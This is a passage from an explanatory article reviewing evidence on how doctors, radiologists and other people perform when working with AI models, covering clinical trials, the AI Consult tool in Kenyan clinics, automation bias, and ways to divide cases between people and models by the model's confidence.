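In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem by changing how the doctor and the model worked together. They kept the vignettes and marking scheme of the 2024 trial and wrote instructions that made GPT-4 act as a colleague with its own opinion. In one group, the model analysed the case first. In the other, the doctor wrote a complete answer, then pasted it into the model with the case. The model could then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. The doctor could argue with it before submitting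 a final answer.

The 70 doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when the doctors went first. The doctor-first group scored 75%, the baseline, before seeing the model's analysis. Some of its gain may come from looking at the case again, but that can't be the main explanation, because the model-first group had no second attempt and did at least as well. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctor-first group's score rose in 52 of 146 cases after it saw the model's analysis and fell in 12.

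The model's second opinion was less independent than the researchers had intended. They told it to disregard the doctor's answer, but its own analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
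|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% to 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% to 90% |

(The range for the model in the last two rows is there because the paper's abstract and its results section give different averages.)

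In every row, the doctors did better with the model than without it, but no better than the model alone. The model's help closed about a tenth of the gap between the unassisted doctors and the model in the first trial, half of it in McDuff and colleagues' and nearly all of it in the management trial, where the gap was small. In the management trial and in Everett and colleagues' trial, the remaining difference between the assisted doctors and the model could be due to chance. So the evidence for augmentation is fairly good, and there is no sign of synergy. All of these models are old, and o1 scored 97% on the six vignettes from the first trial, which would leave a doctor very little to add.

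### A model that checks clinicians in Kenya

Doctors working through vignettes have plenty of time and no patient in front of them. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model during real consultations. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of medical training and a one-year internship. In 2024 the company gave its clinicians a button to request a language model's comments on the current visit, but they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

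The next version, AI Consult, runs automatically, without a button press (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow displays a small bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still reject the advice. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to drop an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

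The timing of the check mattered a great deal. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. The company also had to decide how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red warning. Early versions flagged so many gaps in patients' histories that clinicians could not realistically act on them all, and people who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

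In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. Independent doctors then read the records of a sample of the 39,849 visits in the study. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the advice. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

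Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote that study. A more basic problem is that the reviewers could judge only the clinicians' notes, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. If a clinician asked about a cough but did not record it, the reviewers would see an error, and a tool that only prompted the clinician to record the question would seem to have prevented one.

In a trial at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

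Those raw percentages are slightly misleading, because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 with and 585 without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from thirteen fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients, though a modest benefit remains possible. It also found no evidence of harm. Across both groups, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

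The records improved again. In 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* takes its headline from this result. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for feverish patients, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, but they give some reason to suspect that the notes improved more than the care.

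The result may also be weak because 98% of patients did well without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual whoosh in a baby's heart. She credits AI Consult with stopping her from sending the child home, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, a baby like this might have seemed well for months.

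The model's charges were four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in model charges. A clinic might reasonably keep using a tool this cheap while the evidence of benefit is still uncertain. The same reasoning would not justify letting the model decide alone, which neither study tested.

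### Experiments from other fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and their tasks included judging satellite images and spotting fake hotel reviews. Because some experiments had several conditions, the 106 experiments gave 370 results.

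Because these experiments measured success in different ways, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The trials with doctors also found this pattern of augmentation without synergy.

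The average combines very different results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising the AI's mistakes, whereas people who are worse than the AI overrule it in the wrong places.

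The kind of task mattered too. For choices between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). For tasks such as writing or making images, they did slightly better, but only 34 results were of this kind and the gain could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had chosen its answer, made no clear difference on average.

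These studies end in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, so most of them tested older kinds of AI. The pattern still fits the later trials in medicine, where the model was better alone and doctors did not improve on it. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, where working together might help most.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the result is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant did one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right. That gave participants little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. Only ten of the papers gave participants feedback on the outcomes. When people received both feedback and the AI's explanations,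 the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), although the interval includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combination clearly did worse (g = −0.31).

None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. The idea is plausible, but it would be hard to apply in much of medicine. For example, an emergency doctor who sends a patient home often never hears whether the diagnosis was right.

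### When overruling a model improves accuracy

A little algebra shows why a person who is worse than the model can easily make its answers worse, even while catching many of its mistakes. Let a be the share of cases that the model gets right by itself. Let r be the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. The final accuracy is

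a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts errors that the reviewer repairs. Review raises accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the damage, so that (1 − a)r > aw, or

w < r(1 − a)/a

Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors and the reviewer corrects 50. The reviewer does more harm than good if they also overturn more than 50 of the 900 right answers, or about 5.6%. If the model is right in 98% of cases, the same reviewer corrects only 10 errors, and the threshold falls to 10 of the 980 right answers, or about 1%.

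| Model's accuracy (a) | Limit on w if r = 25% | Limit on w if r = 50% | Limit on w if r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10.7% | 21.4% | 38.6% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Even a reviewer who catches 90% of a very accurate model's errors must leave more than 98% of its right answers alone to do more good than harm. A reviewer who was useful can become harmful after the model is upgraded, even if the reviewer works the same way as before.

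Vaccaro and colleagues cite two tasks from a single study that are useful to compare because the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. That is 17 points above the AI alone, which was wrong in 27% of cases, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone, so they must have replaced at least 5.5% of its right answers with wrong ones. If they also corrected 30% of its errors, they replaced about 17% of its right answers.

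The formula also applies when a model reviews a doctor's answers. If the doctor is right in 75% of cases and the model's advice fixes half of her errors, the advice does net harm only if it also spoils more than 16.7% of her right answers. It is therefore much easier for a more accurate model to improve a doctor's results than for the doctor to improve the model's.

So far, every error has counted the same. If repairing an error does k times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm, the limit becomes kr(1 − a)/a. For example, a reviewer might step in mainly when the model would send home someone who may be having a heart attack. Some of these interventions will be unnecessary, but if k is 10, a reviewer who catches half of the 98% model's errors can spoil about 10% of its right answers, instead of 1%, before the review does more harm than good. The people who set up the review have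 to choose k, which is a judgment in Agrawal and colleagues' sense. They can measure the other quantities by storing the model's original answer beside the final one and checking both once the true diagnosis is known.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. It raises w in the formula. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a human.

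In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases of full compliance, the experts still found no justification in at least 521 of the 805 cases where clinicians set aside some or all of the advice.

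Even if the 232 outright rejections included all 82 warnings that the experts did not endorse, the clinicians would still have rejected 150 of the 918 good ones, or 16%. Under the break-even formula, clinicians who reject every bad warning break even when they also reject 8.9% of the good ones (w). By this rough count, which ignores partial compliance and how serious each problem was, the clinicians would have done better to accept all the advice.

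Clinicians who did not follow the red warnings may have had reasons other than a dislike of taking advice from a machine. Nobody had told them that experts would endorse more than nine in ten of those warnings. Some may have lacked the time or the recommended drug, or had a patient who could not pay for another test. These problems need different remedies than aversion does, and forcing clinicians to comply would not solve any of them.

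### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the opposite failing, a tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, and it lowers r. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial designed to provoke it. The 44 doctors who took part had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which should have taught them to be careful. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically serious mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

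The trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Even doctors who ignored every planted error would have missed out on the help that the other group got. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect the value of good advice, and the trial can't show how much of the difference was due to automation bias.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment that compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice made them about ten times as likely to decide correctly (presumably measured in odds), but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong answers more readily, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Those are the people who most need help and the cases where a second look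 would be most valuable.

Doctors need to know which answers to doubt. A general warning to trust the model less might raise r, but it would probably raise w too, and with an accurate model a small rise in w can cancel a large rise in r. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports an attempt to show doctors which answers to doubt. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each piece of advice. Each score was the average of ratings from three models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to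 13.9.

The result suggests that doctors can learn when to distrust a model's advice. But the traffic light showed a machine's assessment of which answers were wrong, so some doctors may have followed it without thinking any harder about the patient. If the raters can spot errors reliably, a hospital could also use them to have the first model redo those answers before a doctor sees them. Half of the advice in this trial was wrong, far more than a good model would get wrong in ordinary use. Doctors who see a serious error once in fifty cases may find it harder to stay alert.

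### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling, the gradual loss of skill through lack of practice, could lower r even among doctors who stay alert. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

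The doctors were experienced, and the drop is large enough to worry about. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The software also recognises images rather than discussing cases, so the result may not apply to language models.

The change went the other way in Kenya, where Korom and colleagues report that the share of visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% during the study among clinicians with the tool. These clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the model pointed them out. They may also have learned to fill in the record to keep warnings from appearing, which is a less valuable skill, although adding a missing blood pressure reading is useful either way.

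The order of work may help explain the contrast. AI Consult gives feedback after the clinician has examined the patient and made notes, so she still practises reaching her own conclusion. The colonoscopy software marks the spot while the doctor is still looking for it. If this explanation is right, hospitals face a trade-off. Everett and colleagues found that doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model's answer came first. That order may lead to better decisions for today's patients, but it may also weaken the skill doctors need to notice when the model is wrong.

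## Radiology: assigning each case to a person, a model or both

The arrangements in the last section had a clinician and a model work on the same patient. A hospital could instead let the model decide some cases and a doctor decide the others. An experiment with chest X-rays tests that choice most directly. Its model, which is not a language model, reads an image and gives a probability for each of several conditions, and it cannot answer questions. The comparison is unusually clean because the radiologist and the model each estimate the probability of the same condition in the same patient.

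### What radiologists did with a model's predictions

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and its developers trained it on 224,316 X-rays. Its only input is the image, whereas a radiologist normally also has the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change the likely diagnosis. A cloudy patch on the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there has been no cough.

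The researchers varied both kinds of help, so a radiologist might see the X-ray alone, with the model's predictions, with the history, or with both. Most participants read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each of these four ways. To see how the same person's answers change, the researchers also had 33 radiologists in Vietnam read 60 patients' X-rays all four ways, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the model and then again with it. For each patient, the radiologists gave a probability for each medical condition and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

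Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with specialists, who may all be wrong about a case. The specialists had also seen the patients' histories, which probably put the model at a slight disadvantage.

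Even so, the model was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from those without it. Seeing the model's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the model's, but it made the radiologists about 4% slower and no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, however, cut their average error by 4%.

The average effect of the predictions was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero. They got worse when it was in the middle of the range, and when they had been confident, before seeing the prediction, that the condition was absent.

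Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not get worse on average in any of these groups, because they could always ignore an uninformative prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the model's would beat 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the model alone.

### Underweighting and double counting

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

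final log odds = b × (evidence from the model) + d × (the radiologist's own log odds)

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence from the model that adds to her own. In the best-fitting equation, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model about a quarter of full weight and kept most of the weight on their own opinion.

Underweighting alone can't explain the results, however, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't adjust it. The researchers got the best fit when they also assumed what economists call correlation neglect, in which radiologists treated the model's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

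Treating a model's estimate as independent evidence can move a radiologist's own estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that one patient in five has a certain condition. After reading the X-ray and the history, a radiologist puts the probability at 70%, and then she sees that the model puts it at 30%. If the model had used entirely different information, its 30% would be evidence for the condition, because it is above the 20% expected for a random patient. That evidence would raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of 12/7, and multiplying her own odds of 7:3 by that factor would give 4:1, or 80%. But the model used the same X-ray and gave a much lower probability than she did, which should normally bring her estimate down.

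The radiologists made this kind of error. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, but correct reasoning would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, treating the prediction as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction. The radiologists were less accurate in those readings when they saw the prediction.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake makes the advice harmful. In their theory, there are many small, equally informative clues about an unknown quantity. The person and the model have each seen some of the clues, and each estimates the quantity from the average of those they have seen. The overlap is the share of the model's clues that the person has already seen. The person knows how good the model is but ignores the overlap, so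 she counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose that general background knowledge is worth 10 clues, that the person has seen h clues and the model m, and that s of them are the same. If T = 10 + h + m, the average squared error of their estimates is

- person alone: 1/(10 + h)
- model alone: 1/(10 + m)
- person with the model: 1/T + 2s/T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. With invented numbers, and errors multiplied by 1,000 to make them readable, a person who has seen 10 clues gets these results:

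| Clues the model has seen | Of which the person has seen | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| 15 | 3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 15 | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 44.9 |

The two weak models in the table are equally accurate, but one helps the person and the other makes her less accurate. The two strong models are also equally accurate, but the person adds a lot only to the one whose clues are mostly different from hers. The other already has all her clues, and she only makes its answers worse. A model's test score alone therefore doesn't show whether it will be a good assistant.

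Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field of work, because successive models draw on the same information. If so, and if people don't get better at using advice, then in any field a sufficiently good model will eventually do better alone than with a person. The overlap can change, though, when a model gets access to new information. In the X-ray experiment, the patient's history was the main information that only the radiologists had, so they would have less to add to a model that could also read it.

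The theory assumes that people use the model's advice better than they did in the experiment, since its decision maker gives the advice its full weight apart from the double counting. It also ignores the cost of her time. But it suggests a remedy other than training the person. In an interview about this research published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher proposes training models to concentrate on what people are not already looking at. Such a model might be worse at diagnosis on its own but more useful to the person working with it.

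### Sorting cases by the model's confidence

Even if a model's advice doesn't help radiologists on average, a hospital can still gain by giving each case to the radiologist or the model, whichever is likely to do better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, sorting the cases by the model's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 per patient and that a missed finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own choices.

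Who should decide a case depends on the cost of a missed finding. Below about $100, the model should decide almost every case. When a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, the most accurate division makes fewer errors and saves $4.90 per patient in staff time. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, most cases in which a miss is expensive would go to a radiologist with the model's help. Even at $10,000 per miss, though, the model would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would never change its answer in those cases.

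Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's researchers, has since argued for a division of labour in a commentary written with the cardiologist Eric Topol, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

There are several reasons for caution. The radiologists trained on only 50 examples with the model, so they had little chance to learn when it was reliable. Berger and colleagues, discussed in the last section, raised the same objection to older experiments. The calculation also covers one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. And a radiologist who knows the model has handled the easy cases may read the remaining ones differently. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI, which can give reasons and answer questions.

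The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Yu and colleagues (2024), which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a replication with radiologists by Martin (2026), in which those with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital might therefore do better to select radiologists who judge their own accuracy well, or train them to do so, than to withhold the predictions from everyone.

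Two of the same researchers also tested the idea of dividing cases in a study with a language model. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had online participants judge whether statements were true or false, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their method requires measuring only how often people are right after seeing the model's probability x that a statement is true. If the model is calibrated, always following it gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. So if the model assigns 95% probability to an answer, and people who see this are right only 90% of the time, people should not decide those statements.

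People did fall short in this way when the model was confident. The best policy was to let the model decide the statements it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the model's probability for the statements they were given made almost no difference to accuracy. When people had to decide every statement, however, showing it helped significantly, and a simple three-level signal did about as well as the exact probability.

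The researchers then tested five policies in a second round. Their advance plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to judge eight statements under each policy. Each policy's accuracy came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. This is much stronger evidence for sorting than the X-ray study, which calculated the best division but never tested it.

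The fact-checkers erred for a different reason than the radiologists, who had given the model too little weight. The fact-checkers gave it about the right weight but were too sure of their own information. Showing people how often the model is right would be the obvious way to correct the radiologists' error, but the fact-checkers would have needed to see how often they were right themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026. The best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. The argument for involving people in a task like this would therefore have to be based on something other than accuracy.

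### Who should do the sorting

A hospital could also let the radiologist choose which cases to hand over to the model, but an older experiment suggests that this would lose much of the benefit. In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had 449 online workers sort 100 photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog. An image model got 77% right and people working alone got 71.7%. When people could pass photographs to the model, accuracy was 74.0%, still below the model by itself. When the model instead kept the photographs it classified with high confidence and passed the rest to people, accuracy rose to 87.0%.

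The combination worked so well because people and the model found different photographs difficult. People were bad at choosing which photographs to hand over because they thought many hard ones were easy. In a second experiment, feedback on their answers did not fix this. In a third, telling them to hand over whatever they were unsure about raised their performance only to the model's level. The 87.0% was calculated from answers that people and the model gave separately, so it doesn't show how people would have behaved if they had known they were getting only the photographs the model left to them.

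Sorting cases by confidence also has a limit. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, proves that even when people and models all give calibrated probabilities, a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a decision can do worse on some set of cases than the least accurate of them. The only exception is a rule that in effect always follows the same person or model. High confidence from one of them is therefore not enough to decide who should take a case, because the model may be 90% sure in exactly those cases where the radiologist would have been right 99% of the time. To divide the work safely, a hospital first has to measure how both do on the same cases, as the X-ray and fact-checking studies did.

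An average score can't replace this measurement, because a model's reliability varies so much from task to task. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares this variation to a bridge with two-metre spans, which are safe, and eight-metre spans, which sag. The average span is five metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the walk, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A walker who can see the supports can use the short spans and go another way for the rest, while one who can't has to accept or refuse the whole bridge. To sort cases in the same way, the model's confidence has to show which ones it handles reliably.

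### Authority as a reason to make an effort

A radiologist who expects the model to decide may look less carefully, though this section has so far treated the person's skill as fixed. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority in firms to this problem.

A principal, such as a company, has to choose whether an employee or a model gets the final say. In one of their hiring examples, the best applicant for the company is worth 100 to it, but the hiring manager prefers another applicant, who is worth 90 to it. The manager values his own favourite at 1 and the company's favourite at 0.5. Many other applicants would be so bad that nobody wants to choose blindly.

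The manager chooses his effort e, which is the probability that he finds out which applicant is which. This effort lowers his payoff by e²/2. The model identifies the applicants with probability E, its reliability, with no further loss of payoff. Whichever of the two has the final say picks its own favourite if it has the information, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If neither has the information, the company hires nobody.

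If the manager has the final say, he gets his own favourite with probability e. When he fails, he still gets 0.5 if the model succeeds. He therefore chooses e to maximise

e + (1 − e) × 0.5E − e²/2

and the best choice is e = 1 − 0.5E. If the model has the final say, his effort matters only when the model fails. He maximises

0.5E + (1 − E)e − e²/2

and chooses e = 1 − E, which is lower.

Suppose the model is 70% reliable. If the manager is in charge, he finds the answer 65% of the time, but he picks a different applicant from the one the company would prefer. The company gets 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 0.7 × 100 = 83.0. If the model is in charge, the manager's effort falls to 30%, and the company gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 90 = 78.1. The company should leave the decision with the manager, because it would lose more from his reduced effort than it would gain from better choices.

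| Model's reliability | Manager's effort in charge | Company's gain | Manager's effort if the model is in charge | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100% | 90.0 | – | – |
| 50% | 75% | 80.0 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 70% | 65% | 83.0 | 30% | 78.1 |
| 90% | 55% | 90.0 | 10% | 90.9 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 92.4 | 5% | 95.2 |

With these numbers, the model should take over once its reliability passes 87.5%. The table also shows that a company with a model that is 50% reliable would do better to switch it off, because the manager works less when he has it as a backstop. Athey and colleagues show that a company may therefore prefer a less reliable model than it could have. It may even prefer a biased one whose recommendations the manager dislikes, because he will work harder to avoid needing them.

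How much weight to give this depends on the assumptions. The example assumes that the manager finds the answer every time without a model, which is very generous. If effort is twice as burdensome for him, the company gets only 45.0 without a model. With the 70% model, it gets 76.5 if he is in charge and 74.1 if the model is. The model is then clearly worth having, and the advantage of leaving him in charge shrinks to 2.4 points.

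The argument for human authority fails if the manager's effort adds nothing. Suppose he can work out the answer only in cases where the model does too, because both use the same application forms. The company then gets 70.0 with the model in charge, however little effort he makes. With the manager in charge it gets less, since each time he finds the answer he replaces the company's favourite with his own. This is the extreme form of overlap in Amin and colleagues' theory. Effort is worth rewarding, with money or authority, only where the person can learn information the model lacks.

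The theory also assumes that anyone who has an answer is right, and that a manager without an answer accepts the model's. But the radiologists were often wrong without knowing it, and they gave the model's predictions too little weight. Giving such people authority would therefore be less valuable than the table suggests.

The evidence on whether people stop trying is mixed. The radiologists spent slightly longer on each patient when they saw the predictions. The fact-checkers made less effort when the model was confident, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this did little harm to the quality of their information, so there was no reason to hide the model's probabilities from them. Both groups were in experiments, though, and someone who has approved a model's answers every day for two years may behave more like the manager.

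### A worked example with 1,000 X-rays

The numbers in this example are invented, except that a reading costs $10, as in the X-ray study. A hospital has 1,000 X-rays and a calibrated model. For each level of the model's confidence, the hospital has measured how many errors would come from the model, a radiologist working alone, and a radiologist who sees the model's prediction.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Errors by model | Errors by radiologist alone | Errors by radiologist with model |
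|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 80% to 95% | 300 | 36 | 39 | 45 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 35 | 20 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 83 | 95 | 94 |

As in the experiment, the prediction helps the radiologist when the model is sure and hurts otherwise, so that on average it makes hardly any difference. If each error costs $500, three possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Errors | Staff cost | Cost of errors | Total |
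|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads everything with the model's prediction | 94 | $10,000 | $47,000 | $57,000 |
| Model decides everything | 83 | $0 | $41,500 | $41,500 |
| Model decides above 80%, radiologist alone decides the rest | 68 | $1,000 | $34,000 | $35,000 |

Sending the 100 least certain cases to a radiologist prevents 15 errors for $1,000, so this saves money if each error costs more than about $67. Also sending her the middle 300 cases would cost another $3,000 and add three errors.

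That last comparison treats all errors alike. Suppose that in the middle group the model misses 16 sick patients and raises 20 false alarms, while the radiologist misses 9 and raises 30. If a miss is as bad as two false alarms, the radiologist's errors equal 48 false alarms and the model's equal 52, so her time is worth paying for only if a false alarm costs more than $750. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, her total is 120 and the model's is 180, so her time is worth paying for if a false alarm costs more than $50. Whoever sets that ratio is deciding who reads these 300 X-rays, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

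The arrangement also works only if the model stays as accurate as it was when the hospital measured it. If a new scanner raised the model's error rate in the confident group from 2% to 8%, each batch of 600 would contain 36 more errors, all in cases that no radiologist reads. The hospital could pay a radiologist $600 to check a random 60 of the 600, and investigate whenever the check finds four or more errors. If the checks are accurate, this would catch the change about 72% of the time in each batch and raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal batches. Radiologists would also read some ordinary X-rays, which they would otherwise never see.

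## Predicting research results and world events

Dividing cases between people and a model requires measuring how often each is right. Predictions suit this well because the outcome eventually shows which were correct, and in a well-designed test the model can't have read the answer beforehand. Researchers have compared how well models and people predict the results of scientific experiments and world events such as elections. The work on experiments also produced a way to combine a person's answer with a model's so that neither answer automatically overrides the other.

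### Picking out the real result

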